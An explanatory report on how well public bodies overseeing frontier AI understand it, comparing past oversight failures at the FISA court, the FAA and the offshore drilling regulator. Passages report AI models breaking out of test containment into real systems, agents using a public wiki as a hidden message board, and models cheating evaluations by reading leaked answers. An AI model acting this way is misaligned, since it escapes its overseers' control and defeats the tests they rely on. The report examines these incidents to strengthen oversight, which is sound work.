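# Technical competence in the bodies that oversee frontier AI

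## What must a body that oversees frontier AI be able to understand?

Several governments have set up public bodies to oversee the most capable AI systems. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the United States has a testing centre known as CAISI, and the European Union has the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. All three are oversight bodies in the broad sense of public institutions that test, inspect, regulate, review or advise on the work of others, whether or not they can compel anyone to do anything.

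A handful of companies build frontier AI, employ the people who understand it best and see each new model months before outsiders do. An official who oversees these companies but cannot follow what their engineers are doing has to take the engineers' word for it. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, oil rigs and banks, and overseers of intelligence agencies, have faced versions of this problem for decades.

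### Frontier models and how evaluators test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing two of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The set of frontier models changes quickly. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An overseer whose knowledge is a year old therefore knows about models that open-weight ones have already overtaken, at least on cyber tasks.

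Developers make a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, as it processes enormous amounts of data. Nobody writes down the rules of its behaviour, so an inspector cannot read a model the way an engineer reads a blueprint. Overseers depend on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. To test this, she builds a small imitation network, hides a file on one of its machines and instructs the model to fetch it. The network has to resemble real ones, and the solution must not be on the internet, where it could have ended up in the model's training data.

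Then she sets the model up to perform at its best, with software tools, clear instructions and enough time. She needs to find out how much it could do for a skilled and patient attacker, and a careless set-up will make it look weaker than it is. Safety training can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses to carry out an attack may still be capable of it. For this reason, agreements of May 2026 allow developers to give CAISSI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

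Suppose the model fetches the file in three of ten attempts. The evaluator reads the transcripts, the full logs of what the model wrote and which commands it ran. She finds that the test software crashed halfway through four of the seven failed attempts, and that in one of the three successes the model read the answer in a set-up file that somebody had forgotten to delete. That leaves two real successes in five valid attempts, too few to conclude much, so she fixes both faults and runs the test many more times. Someone who had never worked with such systems might well have reported a 30 percent success rate. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's page at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a CAISSI research post on models that cheat in tests.

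An overseer has to understand how to contain a model as well as how to score one, because running the tests can be hazardous. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing. The same month, Anthropic said that its models had got into three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. AFP reported both incidents in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

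Much of what affects safety falls outside any test. In August 2026, the European Commission questioned AI developers under its new powers for the first time. It asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A good company lawyer can write a polished answer to each one, so the Commission needs a security engineer, or someone who has monitored models in use, to tell whether the answer describes a working safeguard.

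### What only the developer knows

A frontier developer knows much more about its models than an overseer does, a gap economists call information asymmetry. The developer knows what data and methods went into training, what its internal tests found, and which unreleased models it is running. An overseer learns these things when the developer discloses them or when something goes wrong in public.

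OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Euractiv reported that OpenAI also notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint holds only if the blog post came first.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Cornelißen, drawing on The Next Web, writes that the company's leaders had known for weeks. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission's spokesman would not disclose when it arrived, so nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether it was on time.

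*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. It also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on evaluation results or training compute. This seems right. A legal duty to disclose helps, but an overseer still has to know what to ask for and when an answer is implausible.

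### Expertise, access, authority and independence

Arguments about whether an oversight body is any good tend to conflate four things, though a body can have any one of them and lack another. Expertise is the ability to understand the technology and judge evidence about it. Access means being able to get to the models, documents and people that can supply the evidence. Authority is the legal power to make demands and impose consequences. Independence means having no stake in the answer and being free to reach an unwelcome finding and act on it.

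UK AISI employs over 100 technical staff but cannot order a developer to do anything. The EU AI Office, by contrast, gained some of the strongest powers any government holds over frontier AI when its evaluation unit had only 36 people, as Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

When Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model earlier in 2026, the agency had no authority to require it. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen pointed out at the time that model access would become mandatory, where necessary, only in August. A company that offers access voluntarily can also set the terms or withdraw it.

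An American arrangement is an example of expertise without independence. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, works with other agencies on a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models instead, since their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for funding. The NSA presumably has all the technical skill it needs, but here it is not independent of its own earlier judgement.

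The more familiar worry is that an oversight body will be too close to industry. Capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it regulates, which can happen through incentives, dependence or a shared outlook, without anybody being corrupt. A testing body that relies on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid quarrels with it. UK AISI tests frontier models, employs senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. None of this is evidence of capture, and most of it is probably how the institute became competent. But it shows why expertise and independence are hard to combine in this field, because people mostly learn how to build a frontier model by working at a company that builds one.

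The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers the outside experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate models. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. If the Commission read these criteria strictly, it would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

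### What the three AI bodies may do

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it evaluates models, studies safeguards and advises policymakers. Developers have voluntarily agreed to give it what it calls "priority access to top models". If a company declined to hand over a model, the institute could do little more than complain or publish.

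CAISSI has much the same legal position but a different brief. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce) announced the institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The "super intelligence" in its present name, which dates from 2026, is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. NIST describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing, and its mandate includes unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons.

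All of this depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had them since August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

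The June 2026 order left developers' cooperation voluntary. They may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before its release to selected partners, and the order expressly says it should not be read as a basis for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, according to Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

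Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has had escalating powers over developers of general-purpose models. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger on the scale of the whole EU), *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model directly or through independent experts.

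The July regulation allows that access to include the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Voluntary testers have no comparable rights. But evaluators need to be nearly as skilled as the employees who normally have this access to make use of it.

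Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission its strongest enforcement powers. The Commission may require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access.

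One gap is that developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and the office still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. A larger gap is that an overseer may have the least right to see the models it most needs to know about, those not yet released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that this leaves it uncertain whether the developer's duties apply to a model that escapes during internal testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt, though the Commission has been investigating the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

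Accounts differ on when the AI Office first used its powers. The Chinese commentary gives 29 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives 24 August, which fits the other evidence much better. Virkkunen told Euractiv by 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, and a spokesman confirmed the requests the same day to Borak (2026) of the news service MLex. The 29th fell on the weekend when Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn. The requests went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission has not named. Virkkunen said the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

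Oversight bodies in AI and in older fields have tried several ways to acquire the expertise that such powers, or such voluntary agreements, call for:

- hiring specialists onto their own staff
- borrowing people on secondment, a temporary posting in which they stay employed by their home organisation, or recruiting them from industry
- granting security clearances, official permission to see classified information, so that experts can examine secret evidence
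- convening advisory panels of part-time outside experts
- stationing resident inspectors at the company's site, or relying on the company's own employees to make findings on the regulator's behalf
- bringing in outside testers
- for legislatures, keeping a technology assessment office that studies a technology's likely effects and the policy options

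## What has gone wrong when overseers could not follow the technology?

At least three times this century, American overseers have badly misunderstood what the organisations they supervised were doing. A secret court approved surveillance programmes that did not work as it believed. The aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding software that later contributed to two crashes. In the years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, some of the government's offshore drilling inspectors relied on the companies they inspected to explain the equipment.

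An overseer can fail because it does not understand the technology, but also because nobody showed it the facts, because somebody misdescribed them, or because it had reasons not to look too hard. A useful test of whether lack of understanding was the cause is whether a far more skilled overseer, with the same information and legal powers, would have caught the problem.

### The phone records and the alert list

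The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a group of federal judges who review national security surveillance in secret, usually after hearing only from the government. In May 2006 it allowed the NSA to collect phone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what anyone said. Because nearly all the records concerned people under no suspicion, the court let analysts search them only by starting with a phone number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups.

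In August 2006 the NSA told the court that it kept an "alert list" of 3,980 phone numbers and compared it every day with incoming call records. It said that every foreign number on the list had met the suspicion standard, and that the domestic numbers either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a foreign number that met the standard. The NSA gave much the same description in every later report, up to December 2008.

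In fact, the list included any number that interested the NSA's counterterrorism analysts. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on it in January 2009, about 11 percent, had met the legal standard. The NSA had been searching the call records for unapproved numbers every day since the programme began.

The court learned of this from the Justice Department. The alert list came up when department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009 (Department of Justice, 2009), and the department notified the court six days later. On 28 January the judge in charge, Reggie Walton, ordered the government to name everyone in the executive branch who had known (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009).

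The NSA gave two explanations, one of which was that some of its staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data and so did not apply to checks on records as they arrived. Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", because the NSA could then have avoided the rule by choosing when to archive.

The NSA's other explanation was that its lawyers and technical staff had unknowingly used the same terms to mean different things. An NSA lawyer had drafted the 2006 description and asked colleagues to check that it was all true, but the people who knew the system did not correct it. The agency also admitted that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

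Other violations in Walton's order support that admission. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software so that they had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts still searched with another 280 unchecked numbers that winter. In February 2009, when the case was already before Walton, NSA staff found another tool that had been making unauthorised searches since 2006.

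Walton let the collection continue but barred analysts from searching the records unless the court approved the individual search or someone's life was in imminent danger. He also demanded the results of a full engineering review and sworn evidence that the NSA had successfully tested its fixes. Even after that review, the NSA told the court about several more cases of mishandled data that September, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) summary of the litigation for a legal archive.

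A judge with a degree in computer science would have read the same false sentence about 3,980 approved numbers, with no obvious reason to doubt it. An engineer might have asked how many of the numbers had an approval on file, and the answer would probably have exposed the problem in 2006. But the court had nobody inside the NSA to count them. Walton acknowledged that the court had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor the programme.

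So the main failure was a lack of candour, although Walton did not find that anyone had lied. There was also a failure of expertise, but it was inside the NSA, which could not describe the system accurately because none of its own people fully understood it.

### Ten messages in a sample of 50,440

The court's next big surprise concerned Section 702 of the surveillance law, which lets the government monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant for each. The court reviews the rules for choosing targets and for handling what the agencies collect. One method is "upstream" collection, in which the NSA intercepts messages as they cross the internet. The judges had understood that the NSA took individual messages that were to or from a target, or that mentioned a target's address or other identifier.

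On 2 May 2011 the government sent the court a "clarification" letter disclosing that the NSA was taking whole internet "transactions", the units in which data travels between devices. A transaction may hold a single message or many, as when a webmail inbox loads. If a target's address appeared anywhere in a transaction, the NSA took all of it, including messages from people who had nothing to do with the target. Its equipment generally could not tell transactions with many messages from those with only one. The NSA had collected data this way since before the court first approved the programme in 2008.

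The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 describes how Judge John Bates spent five months finding out what this meant. He ordered written answers, had his staff send follow-up questions, met Justice Department officials and held a hearing. Meanwhile, the NSA drew a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the roughly 13.25 million it had acquired upstream in the first half of the year, and its staff reviewed them by hand.

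About a tenth of the sample, 5,081 transactions, were bundles. Ten of those contained at least one message sent entirely within the United States, which the NSA may not intentionally collect under Section 702. That rate implies between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year across everything the NSA acquired upstream. The reviewers could not tell whether another 224 bundles contained such a message.

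Bates then noticed that the NSA had not checked the single messages. When he raised this, the agency offered no estimate, but argued that domestic messages should be no more common among the singles than among the bundles. Bates used that argument to calculate a ceiling. The rate among the bundles was ten in 5,081, or 0.197 percent. About 11.9 million of the transactions were single messages, and 0.197 percent of those is roughly 23,000 in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. The true number could be far lower, because the rate was based on only ten cases. Still, the messages the NSA had not checked might have included several times as many domestic ones as those it had.

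Bates ruled that the NSA's procedures for handling bundles satisfied neither the surveillance law nor the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. Lawfare pointed out that he did not object in principle to collecting bundles and accepted that the technology made it unavoidable. He also approved most of what the government had asked for, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But he complained that this was the third substantial misrepresentation about a major programme to surface in less than three years. The first two concerned the phone records and a programme that collected internet metadata in bulk, in which almost every record included something the court had not authorised.

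Technical skill would have been more useful here than in the phone records case. The misunderstanding was about what counts as one communication, and someone who knew how webmail travels might have asked in 2008 how the equipment handled bundled communications. Once the government had disclosed the practice, Bates and his staff handled the technical detail well. They could demand a sample and question the people who had drawn it. Congress did not give the court the option of appointing outside technical advisers until 2015.

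### How the 737 MAX changed during certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether American aircraft are safe to fly, had much more technical staff than the court. But it handed much of its work to the company it was overseeing. Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's employees check designs against the safety rules on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator supervises them. Most aviation authorities do this in some form, partly because it gives them access to the industry's experts.

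After the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked specialists from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and its own staff to examine how it had certified the aircraft. They reported in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the Boeing unit to which the FAA delegated certification work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, which left two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. Of the 45, 24 were engineers, some of them new and with limited experience. The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the project's certification plans and later added more. It had originally kept safety documents on the flight-control software for itself, but it handed those over too.

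That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing originally designed it for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed when it was near a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further.

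Boeing revised the requirements for its MCAS software but not the safety analysis. The analysis stopped at Revision C, in which MCAS worked only at high speed. Revision D extended it to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had reasoned that the old analysis was sufficient because high speed was the critical case. It also assumed that a pilot would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, during which the stabiliser, moving at 0.27 degrees a second, would shift by little more than one degree. Because it assumed the pilot would correct each activation, Boeing concluded that several would be no worse than one.

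MCAS could act on a reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS activated four times, killing 157 people.

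### What the FAA's engineers knew

The FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, in the words of the Joint Authorities Technical Review. But the information came in fragments and went to separate groups. Many of the documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, and none described MCAS as a complete system. The hazard analysis reached the FAA as a summary, too late to affect the design. The certification plans did not mention that MCAS had been extended to low speeds.

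The reviewers believed that FAA technical staff would probably have demanded a special analysis if they had known the details. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move by pulling on the control column. This judgement was made with hindsight, but it suggests that the engineers lacked information more than ability.

Some of that information was missing because Boeing wanted less scrutiny. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, which record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's staff decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed.

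In March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. The officials responsible learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Four of Boeing's FAA representatives also knew of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, although Boeing had no duty to share the result. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's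 own emails and minutes. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

Both Boeing and the FAA had poor incentives. In a 2016 Boeing survey quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent of responding Boeing employees who acted as FAA representatives reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about consequences if they reported it. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, such as over lightning protection on the 787. The committee's staff called this regulatory capture. Hiring more experts does little for an agency if its managers overrule them.

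The FAA's own ignorance still mattered in one respect that did not involve concealment by Boeing. The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance, which often allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no research behind these numbers. The three-second figure dated back decades, to a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. NASA and the FAA itself had published research showing much longer delays, sometimes many minutes among private pilots. The FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and more of them might well have challenged the assumption before the crashes.

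### What changed at the FAA

The FAA went outside its usual process to evaluate the redesigned software. It set up an independent group of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In its own review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) put the reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues, followed by MCAS's ability to activate repeatedly.

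In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The law also prohibits interference with employees who do the FAA's work and protects their right to speak to its staff directly. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it can delegate findings on critical design features.

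Congress kept delegation, which seems sensible because an office with 24 engineers could not have replaced a unit of 1,500 people, and the Joint Authorities team thought delegation could work safely with adequate supervision. Even with the new duties, however, the FAA still needs enough skilled people to judge what manufacturers disclose.

### Inspectors who asked the companies to explain

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, had less expertise to begin with. It leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and policed drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history.

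That September, an Interior Department safety board reported that the agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. On the Pacific coast, it had five inspectors for 23 facilities. Almost half of the inspectors the board surveyed thought their training was inadequate, and some said they relied on company representatives to explain the technology. The agency had no certification programme for inspectors, and it struggled to recruit engineers because oil companies paid much better.

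*Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the National Commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the Deepwater Horizon spill, describes an agency that lacked the resources, training and petroleum engineering experience its safety work required. The agency's budget had shrunk in the 1990s as companies were moving into deeper water, where drilling is harder and more dangerous.

Four days before the Macondo blowout, the agency approved BP's plan for temporarily closing the well. Under the plan, the crew would replace heavy drilling mud with much lighter seawater, down to about 3,300 feet below the seabed, before setting a cement plug near the top. That left only two barriers, the cement at the bottom of the well and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. The Commission considered this an unnecessary risk. It also found that the officials who reviewed such plans were neither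 required nor prepared to evaluate the decisions that mattered most for safety.

The crew then ran a negative-pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas would leak in. Pressure kept building in the drill pipe, a sign that the cement had failed, but they explained it away. The agency's rules did not require this test or say how to interpret it. A good petroleum engineer at the agency might have questioned the closing plan using only the information BP had already supplied. She could hardly have corrected the crew's reading of the test, because the agency's inspectors visited by helicopter and were not stationed on the rig, whereas American nuclear plants have resident inspectors. Experienced people from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, also misread the test.

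Of these failures, this one best fits the expertise explanation, but the Commission largely attributed the agency's lack of expertise to incentives. Offshore leases brought in billions of dollars a year, and successive administrations and Congresses cared more about that revenue than about safety regulation. The agency had considered requiring companies to adopt formal safety-management systems since the early 1990s, but the industry resisted, and there was still no binding rule when the well blew out. Some inspectors also had personal reasons to be lenient. Interior's inspector general found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies, and that one inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

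Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up in May 2010. By October 2011 separate bodies were collecting the revenue, managing the leases and enforcing safety. The Commission had wanted to go further, with a safety authority protected from political interference, led by a technically qualified director on a fixed term and funded by industry fees. The break-up removed one conflict of interest but did not add any petroleum engineers. To help recruit them, Congress later allowed the department to offer higher pay to engineers and geoscientists in the Gulf.

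## Can governments hire people who understand frontier AI?

Congress responded to the offshore regulator's shortage of petroleum engineers by letting it pay them more. Governments that want AI specialists face a much wider pay gap, because no civil service pays anything close to what the top AI companies do. In autumn 2025, technical staff at those companies could easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and a few had packages worth hundreds of millions, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

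The UK and the EU have both tried to hire people who understand frontier AI. The UK started with a small team that had no legal powers and worked outside many of the usual civil service routines. The EU passed a law first, then staffed the office that enforces it largely under the EU's ordinary staffing rules.

### An exception to open competition

UK AISI started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became an institute that November, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the institute by arguing that governments could not make effective AI policy without understanding the technology better. The organisation started with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures quoted by Transformer. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired it, said its set-up let it work like "great startups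 within government".

The British civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition, which means advertising jobs and judging all applicants on merit, so that officials cannot simply hire their friends. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this process, that the people it wanted were used to faster hiring. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), though that seems fast even for the AI industry.

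The law lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The institute's parent department argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. The Commission responded by trying out "class approvals". Each one covers a type of job in advance, so the institute does not have to make a new case for each hire.

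Suppose the institute meets an engineer who has spent five years testing how well AI models can hack. Under a class approval, it can offer her a job without holding an open competition. The job has to be of the agreed type, she has to pass technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute has to report the appointment. The regulator also limits the number of such hires. It set a low limit at first and raised it as the institute's reporting improved. For the most senior posts, the regulator publishes every exception it approves.

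The Civil Service Commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Its chief executive, Kate Owen, says the arrangement did not lower standards, and the AI Security Institute's selection process supports her claim. Technical applicants take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, although some jobs also require security vetting. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's normal nationality rules.

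But class approvals have drawbacks. An institute that can skip open competition may find it easy to keep hiring from the few companies and research groups its staff already know. The regulator also describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", so people hired this way may later have to compete for a permanent post or leave.

### What UK AISI pays

The AI Security Institute also pays its technical staff more than the civil service pay scale would allow. It gives them a base salary from the ordinary scale and adds a "technical allowance", which they can spend like any other pay. Most offers come to between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to researchers who work on controlling AI agents, lists five levels.

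| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. This lets the institute pay AI specialists much more without raising the salary of every other official on the same grade.

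The allowance is worth slightly less than ordinary salary because it does not count towards the pension. The institute contributes 28.97 percent of base salary, which at level 7 is about £21,600 a year. If it paid that percentage on the full £145,000, the contribution would be about £42,000. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 does not increase pension contributions, since the base salary is the same.

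The institute's highest salary, £145,000, is about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. An engineer who left a million-dollar job for that salary would take a pay cut of about 80 percent.

### Staff numbers and departures

In August 2025 the institute said it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. The annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026), lists over 100 technical staff and access agreements with all the major frontier developers. So the institute was still growing, though more slowly than in its first two years, when it built most of that team.

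Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders have left or changed jobs. Its recruitment page quotes Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Yarin Gal on how exciting the work is, but lists Irving as "former" chief scientist and Gal as "former" research director. An earlier page named Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. By November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running the institute. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team and was the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

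Some turnover at the top is normal in a three-year-old organisation. How long ordinary engineers stay matters more. An engineer who leaves after 18 months takes much of what she has learned about testing models, including the mistakes that never appeared in a report. The institute then has to find and train a replacement while paying a fraction of the market rate.

The AI Security Institute has also lost its original parent department. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department in 2026, and ministers admitted that parts of it had yet to be assigned elsewhere (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its page on the government's website. This may bring it closer to the prime minister, but the old department had negotiated the institute's hiring exceptions,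 and the institute now depends on the Cabinet Office to maintain them.

### What its staff have produced

By spring 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and published a report on trends in their abilities. It had also built Inspect, free software for setting up and running evaluations. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Inspect is used by several other countries' institutes and a number of independent evaluators, some of them in the United States. This is good evidence of technical quality, because they know how to judge such a tool and could have chosen another.

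Developers also appear to act on what the institute finds. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 answer in which the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute's tests had uncovered "a large number" of vulnerabilities, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with them before releasing their models. A company that fixes a fault has in effect accepted that the tester was right. Still, Narayan was praising his own department's institute. The number of vulnerabilities also does not show how serious they were, since one method that reliably extracts instructions for a chemical weapon matters more than dozens that make a chatbot swear.

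A peer told the House of Lords that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch. The peer complained that some of these could have let users obtain instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model "regardless". According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. If the peer's account is right, the institute's staff were skilled enough to find the problem but had no power to delay the release.

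The institute has also pointed out a mistake that less experienced testers could easily make. In July 2026 it warned that the results of cyber evaluations depend on how much computing power the tester pays for. A model that fails on a small budget may succeed if it can work longer or try more often, so developers and policymakers who rely on low-budget tests may underestimate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

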